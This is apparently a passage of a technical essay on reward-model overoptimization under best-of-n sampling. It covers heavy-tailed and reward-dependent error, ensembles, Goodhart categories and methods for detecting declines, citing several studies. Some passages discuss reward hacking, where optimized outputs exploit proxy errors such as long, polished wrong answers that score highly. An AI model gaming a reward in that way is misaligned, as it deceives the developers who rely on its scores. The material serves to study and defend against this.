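An error with ν = 30 degrees of freedom is still heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues show that for a large number of draws n, the remaining advantage over a random draw shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, and reducing the latter to one half takes about a billion draws.

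The peak also comes much later. As a Student-t error grows, its log density falls increasingly fast until the error reaches √ν times its scale, then falls more slowly, so overoptimization starts when the selected answers have errors of about that size. A rule of thumb for the best n is therefore 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student-t variable. The rule gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, while exact calculations for a pool with half its answers correct gave 5, 11 and 22 to 24. For ν = 30 the rule gives roughly 300,000, far beyond the range of the simulation.

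A higher correlation delays the peak in true reward but does not eliminate the later drop. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. The rule of thumb leaves out the size of the error because it assumes that the error is large compared with the range of true rewards. When the error is small, it dominates the scores only of outputs nearer the top of the ranking, which best-of-n reaches at a larger n.

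Whether a combination declines also depends on the distribution of true rewards. When Gui and colleagues replaced the uniform true rewards with normal ones, the number of combinations that declined within the tested range fell from 24 of 54 to 17. Normal true rewards have no maximum, so an excellent output can outscore one with a large error.

### Did unfamiliar outputs cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured?

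Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, which for a reward model means failing outside its training data. They give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model then learns to favour length, even past the point where extra length stops improving an answer. They had seen optimized models write very long answers in other experiments on the same task.

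This explanation combines two possibilities. The reward model's errors might vary more on unfamiliar answers, in both directions, as in the two-variance pool. Or the model might systematically overrate a recognizable kind of unfamiliar answer, as in the example about length. With such a bias, true reward falls if the overrated answers displace better ones, as in a mixture with exploits. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits both possibilities, since a larger model could have less error variance or less bias.

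#### Measuring the average error

The most direct test is to average the proxy's errors on randomly chosen unfamiliar answers and subtract its average error on familiar answers to the same prompt. A difference near zero suggests variance, and a clearly positive one suggests bias. Choosing the answers by score would invalidate the test, because high-scoring answers have positive errors on average under both accounts. Gao and colleagues had a gold model that could score any answer, so they could have made this comparison, but they did not report one.

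Penalizing unfamiliar answers is less informative, because the penalty would help whether the errors on those answers came from variance or bias. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a similar gold-model design and found that a method that produced fewer unfamiliar answers during reinforcement learning also avoided overestimated rewards. The penalty on unusual answers that Yu and colleagues tested also limited the decline. These results support the view that the damaging errors occur on unfamiliar answers.

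#### Comparing several reward models

Another test is to train several reward models and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a component c that all the models share and a component specific to that model. With J models and independent components, the error of the average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(specific component)/J.

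The expected disagreement among the J models, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is (J − 1)/J times the variance of the specific component. It does not depend on the shared component c. In the two-variance pool, five reward models with independent errors would have a disagreement of 20 on unfamiliar outputs and 0.2 on familiar ones. Averaging their scores would cut the error variance on unfamiliar outputs from 25 to 5 and raise the slope of the conditional mean curve there from 1/26 to 1/6. A bias shared by all five would produce no disagreement, and averaging would not reduce it.

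Agreement among reward models is therefore not evidence of accuracy. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error, because adding any quantity to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the models. Two outside measures with independent errors, such as a correctness check and a separate judge, solve this problem.

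Experiments with ensembles have found both kinds of error. In a small simulated environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* found that averaging five reward models removed the failures of agents trained from scratch on the learned reward, apparently because the average varied less outside the training data. For language models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but for many exploits all the members still agreed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested favoured answers that agreed with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest. This shared bias can affect ordinary answers as well as unfamiliar ones.

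#### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues give a different explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and found them approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. They had proved that true reward can grow without limit when the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Since the reward models looked light-tailed, they concluded that the error probably depends on the true reward. They also note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

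For best-of-n, this inference is too strong. Their theorem on threshold selection with light-tailed error concerns the limit of very strong selection. The two-variance pool satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet its true reward falls by three quarters between n = 65 and n = 2,500 before eventually growing without limit. So even with light tails and independence, true reward can decline over the whole range of n that Gao and colleagues could test.

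The inference is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the gold score also rose and then fell. The best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential reweighting, which doesn't lower true reward at any strength if the error is independent and light-tailed. A real training run only approximates the best policy, so the decline suggests that the error isn't independent but doesn't prove it.

If the outputs chosen by best-of-n have a lower average true reward than the pool, the error must depend on the true reward, because independent error cannot cause such a fall, whatever its variance or tails. The parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted eventually falls below the pool's average, but a fitted curve is weak evidence beyond the data. Gui and colleagues measured such a fall with the Starling reward model, where performance declined immediately and best-of-32 chose correct programs less often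 than a random draw. Larger errors on unfamiliar programs cannot explain this result unless those errors also depend on whether the program is correct.

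## Checking for error that depends on the true reward

Error that depends on the true reward can cause a decline, but whether it does depends on the form and strength of the dependence. At the basketball trial, weak players might stand on tiptoe, which would raise their measured heights on average. Or the coach might know the best players' exact heights from match programmes but have only rough guesses for everyone else, so the size of the error would depend on ability.

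### Correlated Gaussian error

If V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, then U = V + X and V are jointly Gaussian too. The conditional mean curve is therefore a straight line, with slope

(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

Dependence can change the slope or reverse its sign, but the expected true reward remains linear in the proxy reward, so it never peaks and then falls. The table varies only the covariance, keeping the variance of the true reward at 1 and that of the error at 3, as in the earlier worked example.

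| Covariance c | Slope of m | Correlation ρ | Gain in true reward at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same slope for very high cut-offs, assuming that the true reward has a larger variance than the error. This assumption rules out the last two rows, because the covariance c cannot exceed σ_Vσ_X in absolute value, so σ_V² + c is positive whenever σ_X is smaller than σ_V.

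They also conclude that a positive covariance lowers the expected true reward and a negative one raises it. This holds at a fixed proxy reward but can fail when n is fixed in best-of-n sampling. Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5. Raising the covariance from 0 to 0.4 lowers the slope from 0.67 to 0.61, so an output with a given proxy reward has a lower true reward on average. But the proxy rewards are also more spread out, and the correlation rises from 0.82 to 0.92. The gain from best-of-100 therefore increases from 2.05 to 2.31. A developer who chooses n should look at the correlation rather than the slope.

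### Error whose average depends on the true reward

In the Gaussian case, the error equals a multiple of the true reward plus independent noise, so its average changes by the same amount for each extra point of true reward. To allow other patterns, let h(v) be the average proxy reward of outputs whose true reward is v, and suppose that

U = h(V) + Z,

where Z is normal with variance s² and independent of V. The proxy overrates outputs at v by h(v) − v on average. An identity in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) then gives the slope of the conditional mean curve:

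m′(u) = Cov(V, h(V) | U = u)/s².

The covariance is among outputs with the same proxy reward u. If h never falls, V and h(V) rise together, so this covariance cannot be negative and m never falls. A proxy can therefore overrate every bad output without making m fall, as long as better outputs still score higher on average. For example, a proxy that gives an average of 3 to answers worth 1 and an average of 6 to answers worth 8 makes large errors on both groups but still ranks them correctly. For m to fall anywhere, the overrating must shrink by more than one point for some one-point increase in true reward.

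If h does fall somewhere, m may still rise at moderate scores, because noise mixes outputs from many reward levels. At very high scores, the outcome depends on where h is largest. Among outputs with proxy reward u, a true reward v has a weight proportional to its share of the pool times

exp[u·h(v)/s² − h(v)²/(2s²)].

As u grows, the first term dominates, and the reward level with the highest average score gets nearly all the weight. If the true reward is bounded, best-of-n therefore converges to that level. If that level is below the pool's average true reward, strong selection gives a lower expected true reward than a random draw.

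#### Reversing the top half or the bottom half

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case without noise, in which the true reward completely determines the proxy. It assumes that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that proxies have the same distribution but rank some outputs in the wrong order. Under exponential reweighting, all such proxies give the same KL divergence at a given λ, so differences in true reward come only from the ordering.

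Their formula lets us compare two proxies that each have a correlation of 0.75 with the true reward. One reverses the order of the worse half of outputs, and the other reverses the better half.

| λ | Accurate proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The two faulty proxies perform almost equally well under weak selection. Under strong selection, the proxy that misorders the worse half performs as well as the accurate one, while the proxy that misorders the better half peaks at 0.63 and then falls towards 0.5, the value of a random draw.

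Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy which correctly ranks only the top 10% of outputs soon comes close to the best achievable result, even if it misgrades the rest. They conclude that overoptimization arises mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward outputs, but this depends on how they misgrade the rest. In their examples with errors among the worst outputs, the proxy reorders those outputs but keeps them at the bottom of the ranking. A proxy that moved even a few of them to the top would cause a large loss under strong selection, as in the mixtures with exploits. Overoptimization therefore depends on errors among outputs with high proxy rewards, whatever their true rewards.

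#### Evidence that reward models overrate wrong answers

In a case study, Yu and colleagues describe a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that their reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all scored answers. The answer was long and laid out in steps, but it did not follow the required format. Gui and colleagues found a similar pattern in the six reward models that gave high scores to too many incorrect programs. The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than the others and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to contain examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations within one shared set of programs and do not show what caused the high scores.

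The proxy might overrate incorrect answers on average or merely score them more erratically. Either would put some polished wrong answers near the top, so neither finding distinguishes the two explanations. Rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score, helps to separate them. If correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores, rank accuracy falls below one half only if incorrect answers have the higher average score, regardless of any difference in spread.

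In the data of Gui and colleagues, four of the six reward models did best at n = 1, with rank accuracies below one half, from 0.387 for Starling-7B to 0.477 for Nemotron-340B. The other two did best at n = 2, with rank accuracies of 0.514 and 0.537. The first four therefore seem to have declined immediately because they overrated incorrect programs on average. For the other two, a wider spread of scores among incorrect programs is a plausible explanation, though scores that are not normal could also produce these figures.

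### Error whose spread depends on the true reward

A proxy can be right on average at every level of true reward, and selecting outputs by it can still give worse ones than a random draw. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post that introduced Kwa and Thomas's theorem, sets this as an exercise for readers. In the comments, Kwa and Thomas explain that they kept to errors independent of the true reward because they could not think of a simple enough assumption about dependence.

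Gui and colleagues have since found a fairly simple one. In their Proposition 3.4, the true reward is bounded, and at each true reward v the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). The function σ is continuous and is largest at a single reward level. Then m(u) approaches that level as u grows, and so does the expected true reward under best-of-n as n grows. So if the proxy is noisiest on the worst outputs, strong enough selection returns those outputs.

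To see why, write out the logarithm of the density of a proxy reward u among outputs with true reward v, leaving out a constant:

−u²/(2σ²(v)) + uv/σ²(v) − v²/(2σ²(v)) − log σ(v).

The u² term depends on the true reward v only through σ(v), and v itself first appears in the u term. If σ is constant, the u² term is the same for every reward level, and the u term favours the highest true reward. If σ varies, the u² term outweighs the other terms once u is large enough, and it favours the reward level with the largest error.

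Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have a true reward of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a true reward of 0 and an error standard deviation of 1.5. At a proxy reward of 2, 69% of answers are correct. The share drops to 37% at a proxy reward of 4 and to less than 2% at 6. Correct answers score higher on average, but very high scores come mostly from incorrect answers with large positive errors.

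Gui and colleagues extend this into an order of priority for determining whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the highest scores. The class whose scores have the heavier tail dominates. If the tails have the same shape, the class with the larger spread dominates. The higher average score decides the outcome only if the spreads are also equal.

#### Simulations with increasing and decreasing error

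Gui and colleagues tested the proposition with the same uniform true rewards, six correlations and limit of n = 512 as in their other simulations. The true rewards run from −√3 to √3, with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard deviation of the error either increased or decreased exponentially with true reward, by a factor of e², or about 7.4, across the range.

When the error was largest for the best outputs, the true reward was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. When the error was largest for the worst outputs, the true reward rose and then fell at four of the six.

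| Correlation | n at the peak when the worst outputs have the largest error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | no decline detected up to n = 512 |

The drop in average true reward from its peak to n = 512 ranged from 1.939 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.600 at a correlation of 0.8. No output has a true reward above √3, or 1.732, so a drop of 1.939 must have taken the average below zero, which is the average for a random draw. Independent normal error cannot produce any decline at these correlations. At a correlation of 0.5, the error's standard deviation in this simulation is about 3.5 for the worst outputs and 0.47 for the best.

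At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-512 was much worse than best-of-32. High rank accuracy therefore does little to rule out this kind of error, because most pairs consist of two ordinary outputs, and few include a poor output with an error large enough to win among hundreds of candidates.

Error can also grow with the size of the true reward, whether positive or negative. This happens when the proxy multiplies the true reward by a random factor with mean 1, which makes σ(v) proportional to |v|. The proposition then predicts that best-of-n converges to the worst output if that output's true reward is further from zero than the best output's. In the simulations of this case by Gui and colleagues, the worst and best outputs had true rewards equally far from zero, so they tied for the largest error. The term proportional to u broke the tie in favour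 of the best output, and no decline appeared.

#### The same effect under exponential reweighting

Exponential reweighting multiplies the weight of each true reward v by e^(λv), and also by the average of e^(λX) among outputs with that true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the second factor as an extra distortion that depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies with true quality. The factor cancels when the error is independent. If the error at v is normal with mean b(v) and variance σ²(v), the factor is

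exp[λb(v) + λ²σ²(v)/2].

The effect of the average error grows in proportion to λ and that of the variance in proportion to λ², so under strong reweighting the reward level with the largest variance again dominates. In the paper's two-point example, training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward appeared predictive in the training data.

A developer with a random sample of labelled outputs can check for both kinds of dependence by grouping the outputs by true reward and comparing the average and spread of the proxy reward across groups. It is a warning sign if the average falls as true reward rises, or if the spread is largest in a low or middle group. The sample should come from the unselected pool, because selecting outputs by proxy reward would distort the averages and spreads.

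### When only ordinary outputs have error

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that complicated plans are probably harder to evaluate than simple ones, but that very good plans are sometimes easier to evaluate, as when a computer can check a formal proof. However, in a counterexample posted under it, accurate scores for the best outputs make strong selection much less effective.

The counterexample answers one author's conjecture that light-tailed error at every level of true reward might be enough to prevent a return to the pool's average. Let the true reward V be standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise there is no error. The proxy U is therefore right on average at every true reward, and exactly right for the best and worst outputs. If the error had variance 4 for every output, the average true reward of outputs with U ≥ t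 would grow without limit as the cut-off t rose. For the counterexample, the commenter guesses that this average, E[V | U ≥ t], tends to 0.

It tends to 1, the upper edge of the noisy band. Outputs above the band need a true reward of at least t to pass the cut-off, and the share of the pool with such a reward shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Outputs near the top of the band can pass with an error of about t − 1, whose probability shrinks only like e^(−(t−1)²/8). For large t, nearly all the selected outputs therefore come from the band. Every output in the band has the same error variance, so the u² terms are equal and the relative weights depend on the next term. That term multiplies the weight of a true reward v by e^(uv/4), which concentrates the selection at the largest v in the band.

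The average true reward approaches this limit by a long detour.

| Cut-off t | Share of the pool kept | Kept outputs from the noisy band | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68% | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 34% | 60% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 83% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 97% | 0.34 |
| 3.6 | 3% | 99% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.00004% | over 99.9% | 0.57 |

The average peaks at about 0.74 near t = 1.1 and falls to about 0.31 near t = 3.6. It returns to its peak only near t = 18, a score that fewer than one output in 10¹⁷ reaches. Even at t = 100, it is only 0.96. Given the correlation of 0.52 across the pool, the Gaussian formula predicts an average of 0.56 for the top 34% and 1.19 for the top 3%. As in the example with the flipped extremes, mild selection does better than predicted and strong selection does much worse.

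Removing the error from the best outputs does harm because some of that error raised their scores. When every output has error, an output with a true reward of 2 can have an error of +3 and score 5, which lets it compete with ordinary outputs that have equally lucky errors. Without error, it scores exactly 2 and ranks below them. With error on every output, keeping the top 3% gives an average true reward of about 1.0, more than three times the average when the best outputs are scored accurately. This matches the comment's conclusion that success with light-tailed error relies on the proxy overestimating good outputs as much as poor ones.

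The decline is milder under exponential reweighting, where the average true reward peaks at 0.46 near λ = 0.85, dips to 0.43 and then rises towards 1.

With the corrected limit of 1, the counterexample shows that the true reward need not grow without bound, but it does not refute the original conjecture, because 1 is still better than the pool's average of 0. We can refute the conjecture by moving the band so that only outputs with true rewards between −2 and −1 have error. The same argument then gives a limit of −1, which is worse than a random draw on average.

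A developer who knows which scores are exact can avoid this loss, which comes from ranking exact and noisy scores on a single scale. In the original example, any error-free output with a score above 1 is better than every output in the noisy band, so the developer should choose among the error-free outputs first. The same problem could arise when a developer mixes computer-checked proofs with informal arguments rated by a reward model, and ranking the two groups separately could avoid it.

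### Do light tails make dependence harmless?

According to the abstract of Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper, if both the goal (the true reward) and the discrepancy (the error) are light-tailed, "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". In the examples above, both are light-tailed, yet dependence turns a steady rise into a decline.

The conflict is with the abstract's wording, not the theorem. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their result only for a goal and discrepancy that are jointly Gaussian, where the goal has the larger variance. In Gui and colleagues' examples and the noisy-band example, the error is normal at each true reward, but its variance changes with the true reward. In a jointly Gaussian pair that variance is constant, so the theorem does not cover these examples.

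Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what happens as the cut-off rises without limit:

- **No Goodhart:** the expected goal approaches its maximum, and the goal and proxy remain positively correlated among the selected outputs.
- **Benign:** the expected goal approaches its maximum, but that correlation shrinks to zero.
- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level that is lower than its maximum.
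- **Strong:** the expected goal approaches its minimum.

When the rewards are jointly Gaussian with a positive slope, expected true reward rises with proxy reward, but the correlation between the two is weaker among top-scoring outputs. If the correlation is 0.5 in the whole pool, it is only about 0.18 among the top 1% of outputs by proxy reward, because these outputs have similar proxy rewards while their true rewards vary almost as much as before. A low correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore not evidence that true reward is declining.

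Applied to the other examples, the definitions give the following results.

| True reward and error | Limit of the expected true reward | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian, positive slope | No upper limit | Benign |
| Jointly Gaussian, negative slope | No lower limit | Strong |
| Bounded true reward, error largest for the worst outputs | The minimum | Strong |
| Noisy band between −1 and 1 | 1 | Weak |
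| Independent error with two variances | No upper limit | Benign |

The noisy-band example would be benign if its error were independent and light-tailed, so dependence changes its category. The second row shows that dependence can change the category even of a jointly Gaussian pair if the error has the larger variance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed error in which the goal falls to its minimum. The goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1. In the simplest version, the discrepancy is 1 plus an exponential variable whose mean is the reciprocal of the goal, so the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. The expected goal falls roughly in proportion to 1/t as the cut-off t rises. If the error had the same heavy tail but were independent of the goal, the expected goal could only return to the pool's average.

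In the general version, the goal falls in proportion to 1/t^(b−1), where b is larger for lighter tails, so a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. This happens because a lighter tail makes an error of a given large size less likely except in outputs whose goal is very close to zero, so those outputs make up more of the selection. A developer who found that one proxy had lighter-tailed errors than another could not conclude that the first was safer without also knowing which outputs had the large errors.

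These categories describe only what happens as selection grows without limit. The pool with two levels of independent error counts as benign despite its long decline. Conversely, a true reward that rises steadily and levels off below its maximum counts as weak, although stronger selection never lowers it.

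## Testing a real reward model for a decline

Developers always select from a finite number of outputs, n, so they need to know how true reward behaves at the values of n they can use in practice. They can measure this if they can obtain true rewards for a sample of outputs, for example from human raters, unit tests or a much stronger reward model.

### Collecting outputs and computing the Gaussian forecast

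The developer first draws K outputs for each of several hundred prompts and records both rewards for every output. The outputs should come from the model the developer plans to deploy, because a proxy can work well on one model's outputs and badly on another's. Gui and colleagues saw this with Eurus-RM-7B on programming problems. When Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, those in the top eighth by proxy score were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top eighth were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and the best-of-n result at n = 32 was 0.178 below its peak.

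The next step is to forecast the gain as if each prompt's outputs were jointly Gaussian. For each prompt, ρσ_V is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. The forecast gain is the average of ρσ_V over prompts, multiplied by M_n. The forecast is a straight line when plotted against M_n instead of n, so a bend in the measured curve is easy to see.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the forecast is only a rough baseline, because a reward with two values cannot be normally distributed. For example, if half of all answers are correct and ρ = 0.5, the forecast accuracy passes 100% at about n = 27. Measured accuracy below the forecast is therefore not a concern in itself, but a decline in accuracy as n grows suggests overoptimization.

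### Plotting true reward by proxy rank

The developer then ranks the K outputs for each prompt by proxy reward and averages the true rewards at each rank over all prompts. Plotting these averages against rank estimates the conditional mean of the true reward at each quantile of the proxy. Ranking within prompts prevents differences between easy and hard prompts from affecting the plot.

The departures described earlier change this plot in different ways, and two further checks help tell them apart. One is to look at which outputs collect at each end of the ranking. The other is to group a random sample of outputs by true reward and compare the groups' proxy rewards.

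| Situation | Average true reward by proxy rank | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian | Rises throughout, in a straight line if ranks are converted to normal quantiles | True rewards scatter equally at every rank |
| A few high-scoring exploits | Rises, then drops near the top | The highest-ranked outputs split into a good group and a bad one |
| Independent error that is larger on unusual outputs | Returns towards the pool's average at the top, and at the bottom too if errors are symmetric | Unusual outputs collect at both ends |
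| Bad outputs overrated on average | Falls where the overrated outputs collect, possibly to below the pool's average | Average proxy reward falls as true reward rises |
| Error most variable for bad outputs | Can fall below the pool's average at the top, with bad outputs at the bottom as well | Proxy rewards spread most widely among bad outputs |

The top few percent need to be checked separately because they supply most of the winners at large n. Gui and colleagues take the average true reward of the top eighth and subtract the pool's average. A negative difference means the top eighth is worse on average than a random draw, but a positive one does not rule out a decline. In the earlier pool with 1% exploits, the top eighth averages about 0.6 above the whole pool, yet expected true reward falls from 0.51 at n = 9 to 0.20 at n = 32. Comparing neighbouring bands reveals the problem, since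 the top 3% of that pool has an average true reward of 0.14, against 0.76 for the rest of the top eighth.

If the error seems independent of the true reward, Gui and colleagues also suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. A line that falls ever more steeply indicates normal error, a straight line indicates Laplace error, and a line that flattens out indicates a heavy tail. The plot needs many high-scoring incorrect answers, and Gui and colleagues did not try it on their pools of 32.

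### Estimating the best-of-n curve with intervals

The same data give the best-of-n curve for every n up to K, without any new sampling. Imagine drawing n of the K outputs at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. If v_j is the true reward of the output ranked j-th from the bottom, the average result over all possible draws is

B̂(n) = Σ v_j · C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), summed from j = n to K,

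where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four outputs and n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest rank are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The estimate is unbiased. If several outputs have the same proxy reward, each takes the average true reward of the tied group. Ties are common: for a typical combination of task and reward model in the data of Gui and colleagues, 73% of prompts had at least one.

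Gui and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the outputs to a prompt together. They count a decline as real only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the largest n lies above zero. The interval has to account for their choosing the peak after seeing the curve. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck, so with an ordinary interval they would find declines too often.

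Detecting a small decline requires many prompts. For Eurus-RM-7B on the programming problems, the measured drop across 507 prompts was 0.059, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.100. Confirming a drop of 0.02 would take roughly four times as many prompts.

### Choosing a limit on n

Luck also affects the choice of n. A developer who picks the best n on a set of prompts and reports the result on the same prompts will overstate the benefit. To avoid this, the developer can split the prompts in half, choose n on one half, and compare it on the other half with the n they would otherwise have used. Swapping the halves gives a second test.

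Gui and colleagues compare the average true reward at eight values of n from 1 to 32 and choose the one with the highest average. This avoids an error possible with HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, which can select a minimum instead of a peak. But Gui and colleagues limit n only if the top eighth is worse than the pool's average on the first half. In the exploit example, their rule would leave n at 32, although n = 9 is much better. Choosing n from the curve in every case would avoid that loss, but would sometimes give a needlessly small n when the curve is nearly flat.

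### Why a pool cannot certify larger values of n

The test's results do not reliably extend to n above K. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the expected true reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true rewards, the same bound that Gui and colleagues proved for rare scoring mistakes. For a defect in the top 0.1%, this is about 3% of the range at n = 32. The defect is therefore nearly undetectable until n is near 1/δ.

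In the earlier pool with 0.01% exploits, expected true reward at n = 32 is 1.025, against 1.035 without exploits. That difference is far too small to detect with 500 prompts, yet expected true reward falls after about n = 440. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen with any pool. For any K, there is a conditional mean curve that gives almost the same results up to n = K but makes the expected true reward of best-of-n return to the pool's average at larger n.

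Using more prompts narrows the intervals but does not remove this limit. The highest-scoring of 32 outputs may be in the top 0.1% of what the model would write for that prompt, or only in the top 5%, and we can't tell which from its rank among the 32. Only sampling more outputs per prompt can settle this.

A larger pool need not cost much more if most of the money goes to obtaining true rewards rather than to generation or proxy scoring. With 10,000 outputs to a prompt, the winner of best-of-1,000 is among the 50 with the highest proxy scores more than 99% of the time. A developer could therefore score all 10,000 with the proxy and obtain true rewards for only those 50, plus a small random sample to estimate the pool's average.

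### Histograms, correlations and pairwise accuracy

The distribution of proxy scores cannot substitute for this labelling, because it cannot rule out a decline under best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing each score with the normal quantile of its rank makes the distribution of any continuous proxy normal without changing which response best-of-n selects.

Besides the Starling scores described earlier, Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores that a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and these also looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal. Kwa and colleagues regarded the results as evidence of light-tailed error, but noted that light-tailed scores do not strictly imply it. Such a histogram is weak evidence about whether a reward model will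 cause a decline, because Starling caused one of the largest declines that Gui and colleagues measured on programs.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail of the proxy scores separately for each prompt. It uses the Hill estimator, which infers how heavy a tail is from the most extreme values in a sample. Using few of these values makes the estimate noisy, while using many biases it by including ordinary outputs. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the proxy. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the highest scores was worse than guessing at predicting which reward models needed a limit on n.

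*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* goes further and estimates a stopping point without labels. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This applies when correct answers have the higher mean score and incorrect answers have the wider spread. The method fits two normal distributions to the unlabelled scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. That assumption would fail if the reward model scored incorrect answers higher on average. The formula is also very sensitive to the standard deviation of the incorrect answers' scores. If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers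 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the 1.5 to 1.4 raises n* to 23.

Overall correlation uses the true rewards, but the bulk of the pool determines it. The earlier pools with 0.1% and 0.01% exploits had nearly the same correlation but very different results at n = 1,000.

Rank accuracy has a similar limitation. For one prompt with a share p of correct answers and rank accuracy A, the gain from the second draw is exactly

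B(2) − B(1) = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

Accuracy above one half therefore guarantees an improvement at n = 2 and nothing beyond that.

#### Testing a forecast based on accuracy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts overoptimization. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. Wen and colleagues then ran best-of-n with n up to 1,280 on 2,733 prompts.

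Their forecast assumes a normal true reward and independent normal noise. Under these assumptions, rank accuracy determines the ratio of the true gain to the proxy gain, which equals ρ². Wen and colleagues computed the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

ρ = sin(π(A − ½)).

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 and a ratio of one half. The ratio measures the gap between the proxy and true rewards. It comes from the jointly Gaussian model, in which optimizing the proxy never makes the true reward decline.

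The measured ratios included outliers that did not fit the forecast, and proxies of similar accuracy behaved very differently. True reward hardly fell as n grew when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels, but it clearly declined for nearly all the proxies when it came from a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. These declines rule out joint normality in the second case, whatever the proxies' accuracy. The outliers are weaker evidence because Wen and colleagues normalized the scores first. If that gave both rewards unit variance, the expected ratio under joint normality would be ρ instead of ρ².

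Accuracy still helped predict what share of the achievable improvement best-of-n obtained, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For a fixed total number of outputs, the prediction was generally better with more outputs per prompt than with more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the total grew.

### Results for 65 combinations of task and reward model

The largest application of the procedure is by Gui and colleagues, who used the public dataset PPE. Its five tasks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Each task has roughly 510 prompts, and each prompt has 32 answers, written by four language models. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 combinations of reward model and task.

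All six combinations in which the top eighth of answers was worse than the pool's average were in programming, where this happened with nearly half of the thirteen reward models.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top eighth minus pool average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
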